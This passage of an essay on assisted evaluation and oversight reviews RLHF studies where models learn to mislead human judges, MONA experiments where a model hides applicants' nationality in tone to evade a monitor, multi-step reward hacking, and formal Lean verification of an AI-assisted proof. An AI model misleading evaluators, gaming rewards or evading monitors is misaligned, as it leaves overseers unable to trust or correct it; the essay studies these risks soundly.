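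These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the generous scoring. The researchers also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and two models that choose the same wrong option might still find different problems in a long piece of code.

### Training that makes mistakes more convincing

Training can also make mistakes harder for people to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged each model's output from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

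After RLHF, people approved more of the models' work, although it was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers to the story questions that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points under one of two reward models. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18.3 points. The story model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The programming model wrote code that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

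The evidence from the story questions now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model didn't see the stories at all. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could reliably tell which answers were right, so training could reward little besides sounding persuasive.

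Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used a general-purpose reward model, this time with a newer language model, the full stories for both models and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result.

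The 2024 paper's first author defended the reward model's limited information by saying that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other evidence to help them. They found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. This puts the programming result in doubt but doesn't overturn it, because they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how strongly this experiment shows it.

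*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence for the general concern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating. On a set of marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with literally true statements.

None of these experiments tested whether an AI critic could undo the damage. A critic could expose an invented quotation by searching the story for it. A flawed program that passes every simple test is harder to expose, because the critic has to find an input that makes it fail.

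### Which critics faced a policy trained against them

The trend and the training behind it differ between domains. Only DeepSeek trained a policy on the verdicts of the critic being studied and retrained the critic in response.

| Domain | Trend as models improved | Was either side trained against the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | Helpful self-critiques increased faster than summaries became harder to criticise | No |
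| Questions with known answers (Zhou and colleagues) | Verifiers missed more mistakes by stronger models, and stronger verifiers helped little on hard questions | No |
| Factual knowledge (Davidson and colleagues) | Recognition came before recall, and the gap usually closed with more training | No |
| Mathematical proofs (Shao and colleagues) | The verifier stayed useful while the prover reached a high level | Yes, with repeated retraining of the verifier |
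| Code (Trębacz and colleagues) | The reviewer found fewer known bugs in model-written code than in human code | Not directly, since the code writer trained on separate automated checks |

The proof results are the best evidence that a critic can keep up with a model trained against it, but they come from a crisp task where experts could grade the first proofs and check the final ones. The unfavourable results of Zhou and colleagues may understate what a developer could achieve by retraining the verifiers, which had no special training. The results may also understate the danger, because none of the models tested had been trained to get past those verifiers. For fuzzy work, the closest evidence is still the 2022 study of summaries, in which neither the writer nor the critic was trained to adapt to the other.

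## What a list of flaws leaves out

Most of these experiments either counted individual flaws or used questions with a single right answer. But the engineer could confirm every critique of the database change and still reach the wrong verdict. The change might lack something that nobody mentions, or have one fatal fault among dozens of trivial ones. It might also be a reasonable step in a plan that ends badly.

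### Missing facts and missing ideas

Critiques can catch omissions when the evaluator has something to compare the work with. In the 2022 summarisation study, most of the model's critiques pointed out something a summary had left out. Saunders and colleagues showed labellers up to eight critiques for each summary, sorted by the model's helpfulness ratings. Labellers could adopt a critique with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The critiques helped them find more minor, major and critical flaws, with the largest gain in minor ones. When a writer had planted a flaw, labellers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

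A missing fact, such as the video game in the earlier example, is easy to confirm in this setting because the passage contains everything the summary could have left out.

The engineer has no such text to compare the database change with. Suppose her assistant reports that the new code confirms payments before writing them to disk. She checks this, and the policy moves the write back before the confirmation. The database is now safe but as slow as before. A method called *group commit* could avoid this choice between speed and safety. It collects the transactions from a few milliseconds, writes them to disk together and only then confirms them, which might keep much of the extra speed without losing any payments. If neither the policy nor the assistant proposes it and the engineer doesn't think of it, she will end up with a worse design than she could have had, even if every critique is accurate.

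A good assistant would probably suggest group commit, since it is well known, and the engineer could then build and time it. An idea that isn't in any textbook is harder to find, because the assistant may not suggest it and, as Carlsmith's reader pointed out, people usually can't confirm that nothing is missing.

### Code that passes its tests

Overall quality is easier to study than missing ideas, because researchers can compare a score for one aspect of the work with an expert's verdict on all of it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes such a comparison for code in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed all of the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points either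 way because there were so few tasks. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to *merge* (add to the project) without further work.

Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had problems with formatting or data types. Two had other weaknesses, such as code that was hard to read or maintain. One had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get one of these four ready, about a third of the time the original work took.

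For a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from outside the organization, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks in three projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that has become increasingly contaminated, as OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

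Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate became 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included ignoring the project's standards, breaking other code, and failing to fix the reported problem. The tasks were also small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with 5,000 in the engineer's case.

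The models had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may not apply to systems from late 2026.

Neither study tested AI critiques. Many of the reviewers' objections, such as a missing page of documentation, would fit in a critique that a developer could check quickly. The results are therefore evidence against judging code by its tests alone, but much weaker evidence against judging it by a list of flaws. They do show that short lists can mislead. Every submission METR reviewed in 2025 had at least three of the five kinds of problem it looked for, so if an evaluator had learned of only one and had it fixed, the code still wouldn't have been ready.

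Whole-work review also has a weakness. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. On average, they rated those changes as about 90% of the way to being ready, which suggests that much of the disagreement was over the last few improvements.

### Finished engineering, rejected research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared AI reviews with expert verdicts on whole research papers. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that weren't yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it worked with before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors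 and web access to write a paper. At least one author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did nearly all of the engineering. They repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the agents had relied on hand-picked or artificial data, drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, added little to earlier work and written papers that were hard to understand.

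The agents had received many of these criticisms already. Each could call on a second AI agent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. This AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews overlapped heavily with those of the human experts:

| Question | Human expert's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The agent chose traits that make the test as easy as possible |
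| Personas | One measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| Tables | A few failed signals don't show that no signal works | Six failed statistics don't show that there is no advantage |
| Tables | The paper adds nothing original to earlier work | The result largely confirms what people already expected |

But the AI reviews listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They answered the criticisms one at a time by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing the basic approach. These changes also made the papers harder to read. The AI reviewer of the personas paper complained about a 40-line argument with imaginary referees.

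Suppose a review lists 20 minor flaws and one fatal flaw that matters as much as 50 minor ones. An agent that fixes the 20 minor flaws has dealt with 95% of the list but less than 30% of what is wrong with the paper. An evaluator therefore has to know how much each flaw matters. The human experts could judge this because they had spent months on the same questions. Someone who understands the work less well than the policy might judge it no better than the agents did.

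The tables paper also shows why confirming a gap doesn't fill it. The agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then argued that no such detector could exist. The AI reviewer was right that six failures don't establish this, but someone who accepts the objection still doesn't know what to try next.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the AI reviewer may not have been able to tell good research from bad. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, since it mostly returned a "weak reject". One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

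The human verdicts have limits too. They cover only two questions, which the experts had already answered in their own way, and the experts knew that an AI agent had written the papers. A further run on the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

### Sound steps towards a bad outcome

A plan can end badly even if none of its steps looks wrong. Suppose the policy proposes to stop recording failed disk writes, because the records take up space and nobody reads them. The engineer agrees. A month later, the policy proposes to confirm payments before writing them to disk, and notes that the system has recorded no failed writes for weeks. Each proposal looks reasonable given the information that comes with it, so a critique would have to connect the two to expose the problem.

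If training rewards the policy for the whole sequence, and the first step makes approval of the second more likely, training will reinforce both, even if the policy didn't plan the sequence from the start. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking*, where an undesired strategy earns a high reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient.

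Their method removes the incentive for such strategies without requiring anyone to detect them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action at step $i$ with the reward it earns immediately and the rewards that follow:

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\cdots,$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) credits it only with

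$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}.$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^{A}$ is the evaluator's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. The policy can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the evaluator expects to be useful.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

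Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing either simple or thorough tests, and the code it writes next earns 1 point on the simple tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training credits the simple tests with 2 points and the thorough ones with 1.6. MONA credits both with 1, so the model gains nothing by making its next task easier. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which may have affected how it learned.

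Another experiment shows how little a critic might detect. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made its decisions from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised references to nationality.

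Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more doubt. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score dropped sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, the same change made almost no difference, and the model did about as well as a model can without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and ordinary training still produced the hidden signal, so the penalty doesn't seem to have taught the model to hide it.

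MONA doesn't prevent *single-step* reward hacking, such as flattering a user or writing code that hardcodes the expected test answers. A policy can still mislead the evaluator about the action she is judging. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for her to judge accurately, and assisted evaluation could help her do so.

The evaluator also can't base her approval on outcomes. When the researchers scored each loan summary by the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden signal came back. She has to judge a plan by whether it seems good in advance, so she loses the feedback that often makes evaluation easier than generation.

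A policy trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the evaluator doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players at first but later proved brilliant. MONA would have made that move very hard to learn, because nobody would have approved it beforehand. A policy could still become superhuman if evaluators can recognise good steps that they wouldn't have thought of. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the harm those systems could do was limited.

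MONA therefore changes what evaluation must do to keep pace. It limits the policy to plans whose point the evaluator can see, so she doesn't have to follow whatever plans the policy discovers. An assistant that helped her see the point of more plans would let the policy learn more, but it would have to explain its forecasts. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, traders in a prediction market notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, but don't say why. An evaluator who relied on their forecast would approve the summary and reward the behaviour she wanted to prevent.

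### Ten studies and one assumption

Critiques of individual studies can also miss an assumption that the studies share, as in the ten papers on scheming that Bowkis and colleagues imagine. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

$$0.1^{10}=10^{-10},$$

or one in ten billion. If all ten share one assumption, and each is wrong exactly when that assumption is false, the chance is 0.1. The other nine studies then add nothing to the first.

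Partial overlap is almost as bad. Suppose the shared assumption has a 5% chance of being false, which would make every study wrong, and the rest of each study's 10% risk of error is independent. The chance that all ten are wrong is still about 5%, about 500 million times what it would be if all their errors were independent. More studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such overlaps to AI researchers that share weights and training data, to human reviewers with the same biases, and to methods and assumptions that many studies have in common. Some overlaps are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internal workings. Others can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. For example, suppose two fair coin tosses decide whether studies A and B are wrong, and study C is wrong only when A and B are both wrong or both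 right. Any two of the studies are independent, but the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 4, instead of the 1 in 8 it would be if all three were independent.

The overlaps can also change suddenly. Several studies might assume that a model can't do *gradient hacking*, which means deliberately influencing its own training. If the next model learns to do this, those studies all fail at once.

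Most methods for breaking a judgement into parts don't deal with this problem. In debate, a claim becomes a chain of deductive steps, so the conclusion follows if every step is correct. A safety assessment combines many probabilities, and people who know each one exactly can still combine them wrongly. An assistant that reads all ten studies together could point out a shared assumption, and a person could confirm it by checking each study. Deciding how likely the assumption is to be false would still be a fuzzy judgement.

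Bowkis and colleagues suggest using *Bayesian belief networks*, a tool from other safety fields that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. People can use the map to calculate what the evidence implies as a whole, but it can include only the connections that somebody has recognised.

They also propose having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. A separate agent would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score. People would have far less to read, which could make a shared assumption easier to spot. But the score measures how well the new studies reflect the old ones. If the old ones all depend on a false assumption, the new ones could repeat it and still score highly.

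### A year of work on fuzzy tasks

Weighing flaws, foreseeing consequences and combining evidence are largely fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike tentatively explains his team's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025: the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques don't help with them.

Judging which of two jokes is funnier may be a task of this kind. People usually know at once, and an hour of argument probably wouldn't improve their answers. If Leike is right, the disappointing results are weak evidence about tasks such as judging a research plan, where careful thought may help a lot but reliable labels are scarce. But this is only his best guess, and the essay gives no experimental results to support it. Unreliable labels could also have hidden an improvement. For example, if the maintainers in METR's study had supplied the labels,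 about a third of the human-written changes their projects had accepted would have been labeled bad.

Leike thinks automated alignment research can go ahead without a general solution to fuzzy tasks, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas. They can use the metric "performance gap recovered" for some oversight methods, and automated audits for models in use, where one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. In other areas, he suggests writing a *rubric*, a set of criteria for scoring the work, and refining it until models can't easily score well without producing something interesting.

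A rubric can cover many of the problems that METR's reviewers found. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026, uses rubrics to assess whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours each creating its tasks. The rubrics cover six aspects of a change, including whether it works and whether it breaks existing features. If a rubric requires tests, an evaluator will notice when they are missing. But a rubric can't require an idea that its author never had, and training on the rubric doesn't reward a policy for anything the rubric leaves out.

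Comparing complete outputs can reveal some of those missing ideas. If the policy writes ten versions of the database change and one uses group commit, the engineer can ask why the other nine don't. This works only if at least one version contains the idea, and ten versions from the same model may all lack it. Comparison can also be harder to study than flaw-finding, as Saunders and colleagues found when they first tried to measure how much assistance helped people compare summaries. The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had an especially useful comparison because they had worked on their own papers about the same questions. Evaluators won't have that kind of comparison when a policy works on a problem no person has solved.

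An assistant can also criticise the work as a whole by saying which flaw would change the verdict. One AI review in that study objected that the results depended on conditions the agent had tested only once. A reader can confirm this from the paper, and the agent can repeat the tests to see whether the conclusion holds. The human experts' complaint that the papers were of limited interest is harder to check. METR likewise considers it an open question how well AI judges can provide a training signal for messier, more subjective work.

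## Formal proof as a substitute for human judgement

Mathematicians can establish that a proof is correct without anyone following the argument, if it is written in a language that a computer can check. The computer checks every step, so nobody has to list the proof's flaws or weigh them. In November 2026, people accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on this basis. A mathematician had found it with the help of an AI model, and no human fully understood it.

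### How a proof assistant works

The program that does the checking, called a *proof assistant*, applies fixed rules and isn't an AI model, despite its name. The proof assistant in this case is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

Lean treats a proof as a piece of data and the statement it proves as the *type* of that data, much as a programming language gives 7 the type "number". Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the database keeps every confirmed payment, and she has three smaller proofs:

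- $p$ proves $P$: the database writes each payment to disk before confirming it.
- $f$ proves $P\to Q$: if $P$ holds, every confirmed payment is on the disk.
- $g$ proves $Q\to R$: if every confirmed payment is on the disk, every confirmed payment survives a power cut.

A proof of "if $P$, then $Q$" works like a function $f$ that takes a proof of $P$ and returns a proof of $Q$. If $g$ likewise turns a proof of $Q$ into a proof of $R$, and $p$ is a proof of $P$, then $g(f(p))$ is a proof of $R$. To check it, Lean confirms that $p$ is a proof of $P$, as $f$ requires, and that $f(p)$ is a proof of $Q$, as $g$ requires. Lean would reject $g(p)$, which skips a step, because $g$ requires a proof of $Q$ and $p$ proves only $P$. A long proof may contain millions of steps about as simple as these, and checking them takes no knowledge of databases or prime numbers.

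Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe Lean's design as a small trusted *kernel* that checks untrusted proofs. Everything else, including any AI model, only proposes proofs. A kernel that works correctly rejects any false step, even if the proof's author is careless or deceptive. DeepSeek's verifier, by contrast, is a language model and can miss an error.

Kernels can have bugs, though. In July 2026, Lean accepted a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof relied on a kernel bug and failed once Lean's developers fixed the bug. One protection is to check the same proof with kernels written by different people in different programming languages. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would catch alone.

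### A true statement that says the wrong thing

The kernel can't tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Put formally, for every whole number $n$ from 0 upwards, there is a larger number $p$ that begins such a pair:

$$\forall n\ \exists p\ \big(p>n \ \text{ and }\ p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are prime}\big).$$

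Now suppose that the author writes "if" in place of the first "and":

$$\forall n\ \exists p\ \big(\text{if } p>n,\ \text{ then }\ p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are prime}\big).$$

This version can be proved in one line by choosing $p=0$. Zero is never greater than $n$, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the result has nothing to do with twin primes.

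An author can also make a mistake, or cheat, outside the statement itself. They might redefine "prime" a thousand lines earlier, or include the difficult part as an *axiom*, which Lean accepts without proof. They might also leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. *Did you prove it?*, a Lean community guide for people who think they have proved something, therefore includes checks on whether the project compiles and whether Lean is actually checking the proof.

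People still have to judge the statement, the definitions it relies on and the axioms. These can be far shorter than the proof.

### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number $s$ with real part above 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots,$$

and which mathematicians extend to all other complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at $-2,-4,-6$ and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac12$, which would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be.

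Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note on 20 November 2026 in which he claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files rather than a proof that people could read, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read them.

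Alpöge couldn't vouch for the argument himself. He had worked on the problem since 6 October and says he led Claude to a promising approach, after which it "far outpaced" him. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Outsiders also had reason to be cautious because he worked for a company that had just gone public.

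The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they checked that the problem was correctly formulated, the code compiled, the theorem was the expected one, and the proof was valid.

The formulation was the part that most needed human judgement, and people had written it before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. In ordinary notation, the library's statement is

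$$\forall s\in\mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s)=0,\ \ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\ \ s\neq 1\ \Longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The condition $s\neq1$ is needed because Lean requires a function to return a value everywhere, even at $s=1$, where the zeta function has none. A formal statement can go wrong in details like this. But any number theorist can read the line, and neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write their own version. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the same as Mathlib's.

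Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his own checks. He compiled all 175,187 files without errors. He also found that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof didn't assume the hypothesis or anything else that Alpöge had added. Under one of those axioms, two statements are equal if each implies the other.

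He then ran the proof through other checkers. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean accepted every file, although five needed a second run after reaching a step limit. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the log, Lean's official kernel was still rechecking the complete proof on 22 November.

Two further precautions dealt with the checking software. Lean files can run code while they compile, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with the program that checks it. To prevent this, the checkers worked from an export that contained only the proof and couldn't run anything. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs need assumptions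 of their own, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

Within a day, dozens of people had recompiled the files, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), and none of them had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude.

### Correct but not understood

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He pointed out that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thought on a first look that the proof drew on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, so few people would know all the background.

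For some purposes, this doesn't matter. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming a more general form of the hypothesis. Alpöge's files prove that form for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, so theorems that needed only this no longer need the assumption. But some theorems depend on wider families that the files don't cover, so anyone who wants to use the result still has to read its exact statement.

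In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, distinguishes between knowing that a proof exists and understanding it. Understanding matters more for future work, because people who understand a proof can extend its methods to other problems and make new conjectures. Saha expects mathematicians to shorten the proof reported in the article to less than 10,000 pages, and perhaps less than 1,000.

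Almost at once, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a shorter version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. They also released a version of about 300,000 lines, written to be easier to follow. Both prove the same theorems. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one the next day and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). By then, Alpöge had admitted that his original code contained a lot of unnecessary material and that he had been joking when he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

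Rubinstein has also written an account of the main ideas with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems had done much of the work on both, and nobody had fully reviewed either.

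These explanations bring back the problem that Lean had removed, so for this part of the work mathematicians are again in the engineer's position. The kernel can confirm that each shortened version still proves the theorem, but not that an English explanation describes the formal proof accurately. A reader might find an AI-written explanation clear and convincing but still misunderstand why the hypothesis is true.

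The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". By early December the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize.

### Results that Lean hasn't fully checked

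Mathematics written only in prose doesn't have this protection. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results it hadn't formalized could contain errors. Mathematicians have to referee those by hand, which is slow.

Human work can be just as slow to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician, has written a 940-page manuscript on the Riemann Hypothesis, which by his own account is far from ready. At ten minutes a page, reading it once would take about 157 hours, and a referee could still miss a mistake. Some authors now prefer to wait until the proof assistant Lean has verified their work. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who works on fluid equations, held back a result in September because Lean hadn't yet verified it.

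A formal proof can also leave part of the argument to human judgement. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiled, but the code relied on three extra axioms, each standing in for a theorem from the existing literature. Somebody still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem. If an axiom is even slightly stronger than the theorem, the extension could be false even though every step in the file is valid.

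The two kinds of checking can also work together. In August, Claude produced a partial result about the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and another of its mathematicians studied the work to understand it, while Claude and a third colleague formalized it in Lean. That gave people a reason to trust the result and some idea of why it was true, whereas with the Riemann Hypothesis they had only a reason to trust the result.

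### What the case means for assisted evaluation

The case supports the claim that checking can be much easier than doing. Alpöge and Claude worked for about six weeks, and one checker verified their work in three minutes. But the kernel differs greatly from the assistant that Leike and others propose. It shares no weights with Claude and contains no number theory. It can check a superhuman proof only because Claude and Alpöge wrote out every step in a form that requires no interpretation.

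Writing out every step also defeats obfuscated arguments, because a single false step among 17 million makes the proof fail, even if no debater could have found it. The obstacle used to be the labour of formalizing an argument, which AI has greatly reduced. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took eleven days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s.

The checkable-flaw ceiling still applies, but to the claim rather than the proof. People accepted a proof they couldn't follow because they understood the claim and had good reason to trust the checkers. If the claim had been too complicated to read, or if nobody could have said whether it was the right claim to prove, they would have learned little from the kernel's approval. The Riemann Hypothesis is an unusually favourable case, because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians had studied it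 for 167 years.

Formal proof is particularly well suited to the smaller goal of catching severe failures. An evaluator who catches 90% of data-destroying changes will eventually let one through, but a valid proof that no confirmed payment is ever lost covers every case within its assumptions. Like other screens, however, formal proof gives little guidance towards excellence. The kernel accepted both the bloated and short versions of Alpöge's proof. It also accepted the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, although Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, said the code couldn't go into Mathlib.

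Sernau and his colleagues also aimed to make the proof shorter and more readable. The kernel rechecked each version, so it would have immediately caught any cut that broke the argument. This is safer than relying on a human evaluator, who can get tired or grow used to a policy's style. But a policy rewarded for proofs the kernel accepts would also be rewarded for exploiting a bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

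### From theorems to software

A program is also a formal object, so people can prove theorems about it. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, did this for cryptographic code in real use, written in the programming language Rust. Their method has three parts:

1. Translation tools turn the Rust code into Lean.
2. Libraries of formal specifications supply the mathematics that the code should implement.
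3. AI models write proofs that the code and the mathematics agree, and the Lean kernel checks them.

Klaus and colleagues say that the AI models can't make the proofs unsound. People still have to trust the translation from Rust to Lean, because a proof about the Lean version is worthless if the Rust program does something else. They also have to trust the specification. Cryptography is a good place to start because its algorithms usually have an exact mathematical description before anyone writes the code.

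The engineer would have to write more of the specification herself. She might begin with this requirement, for every payment $x$ and every moment $t$ at which the power could fail:

$$\text{confirmed}(x,t)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{recovered}(x,t).$$

It requires that if the database has confirmed a payment by time $t$, the payment is still there after a power cut at that time. The shortcut that confirms a payment before writing it would fail, because there could be no valid proof that it meets this requirement. She wouldn't have to find the fault or follow a critique of it.

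However, a database that never confirms any payment also meets this requirement, for the same reason that $p=0$ satisfied the faulty twin prime statement. She needs a second requirement, that the database eventually confirms every valid payment, and probably a third to stop it from charging customers twice. She also needs a formal description of the disk. If she specifies that data are safe once the disk reports a completed write, but the real disk reports this while the data are still in temporary memory, the theorem holds for the disk she described and may not hold for the real one. In the earlier example, such a mismatch would make $g$ false, and $R$ could fail even though Lean had accepted $g(f(p))$.

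An AI assistant could help by looking for absurd programs that meet the specification, such as the database that confirms nothing, so that the engineer could see the problem in seconds. Sutherland did something similar when he tested whether Alpöge's proof led to other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The kernel would then check the proof while the assistant helped people check the statement, which still needs human judgement. Tests are also a partial specification, but they cover only the cases that someone has chosen to run.

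### Why a good plan has no such statement

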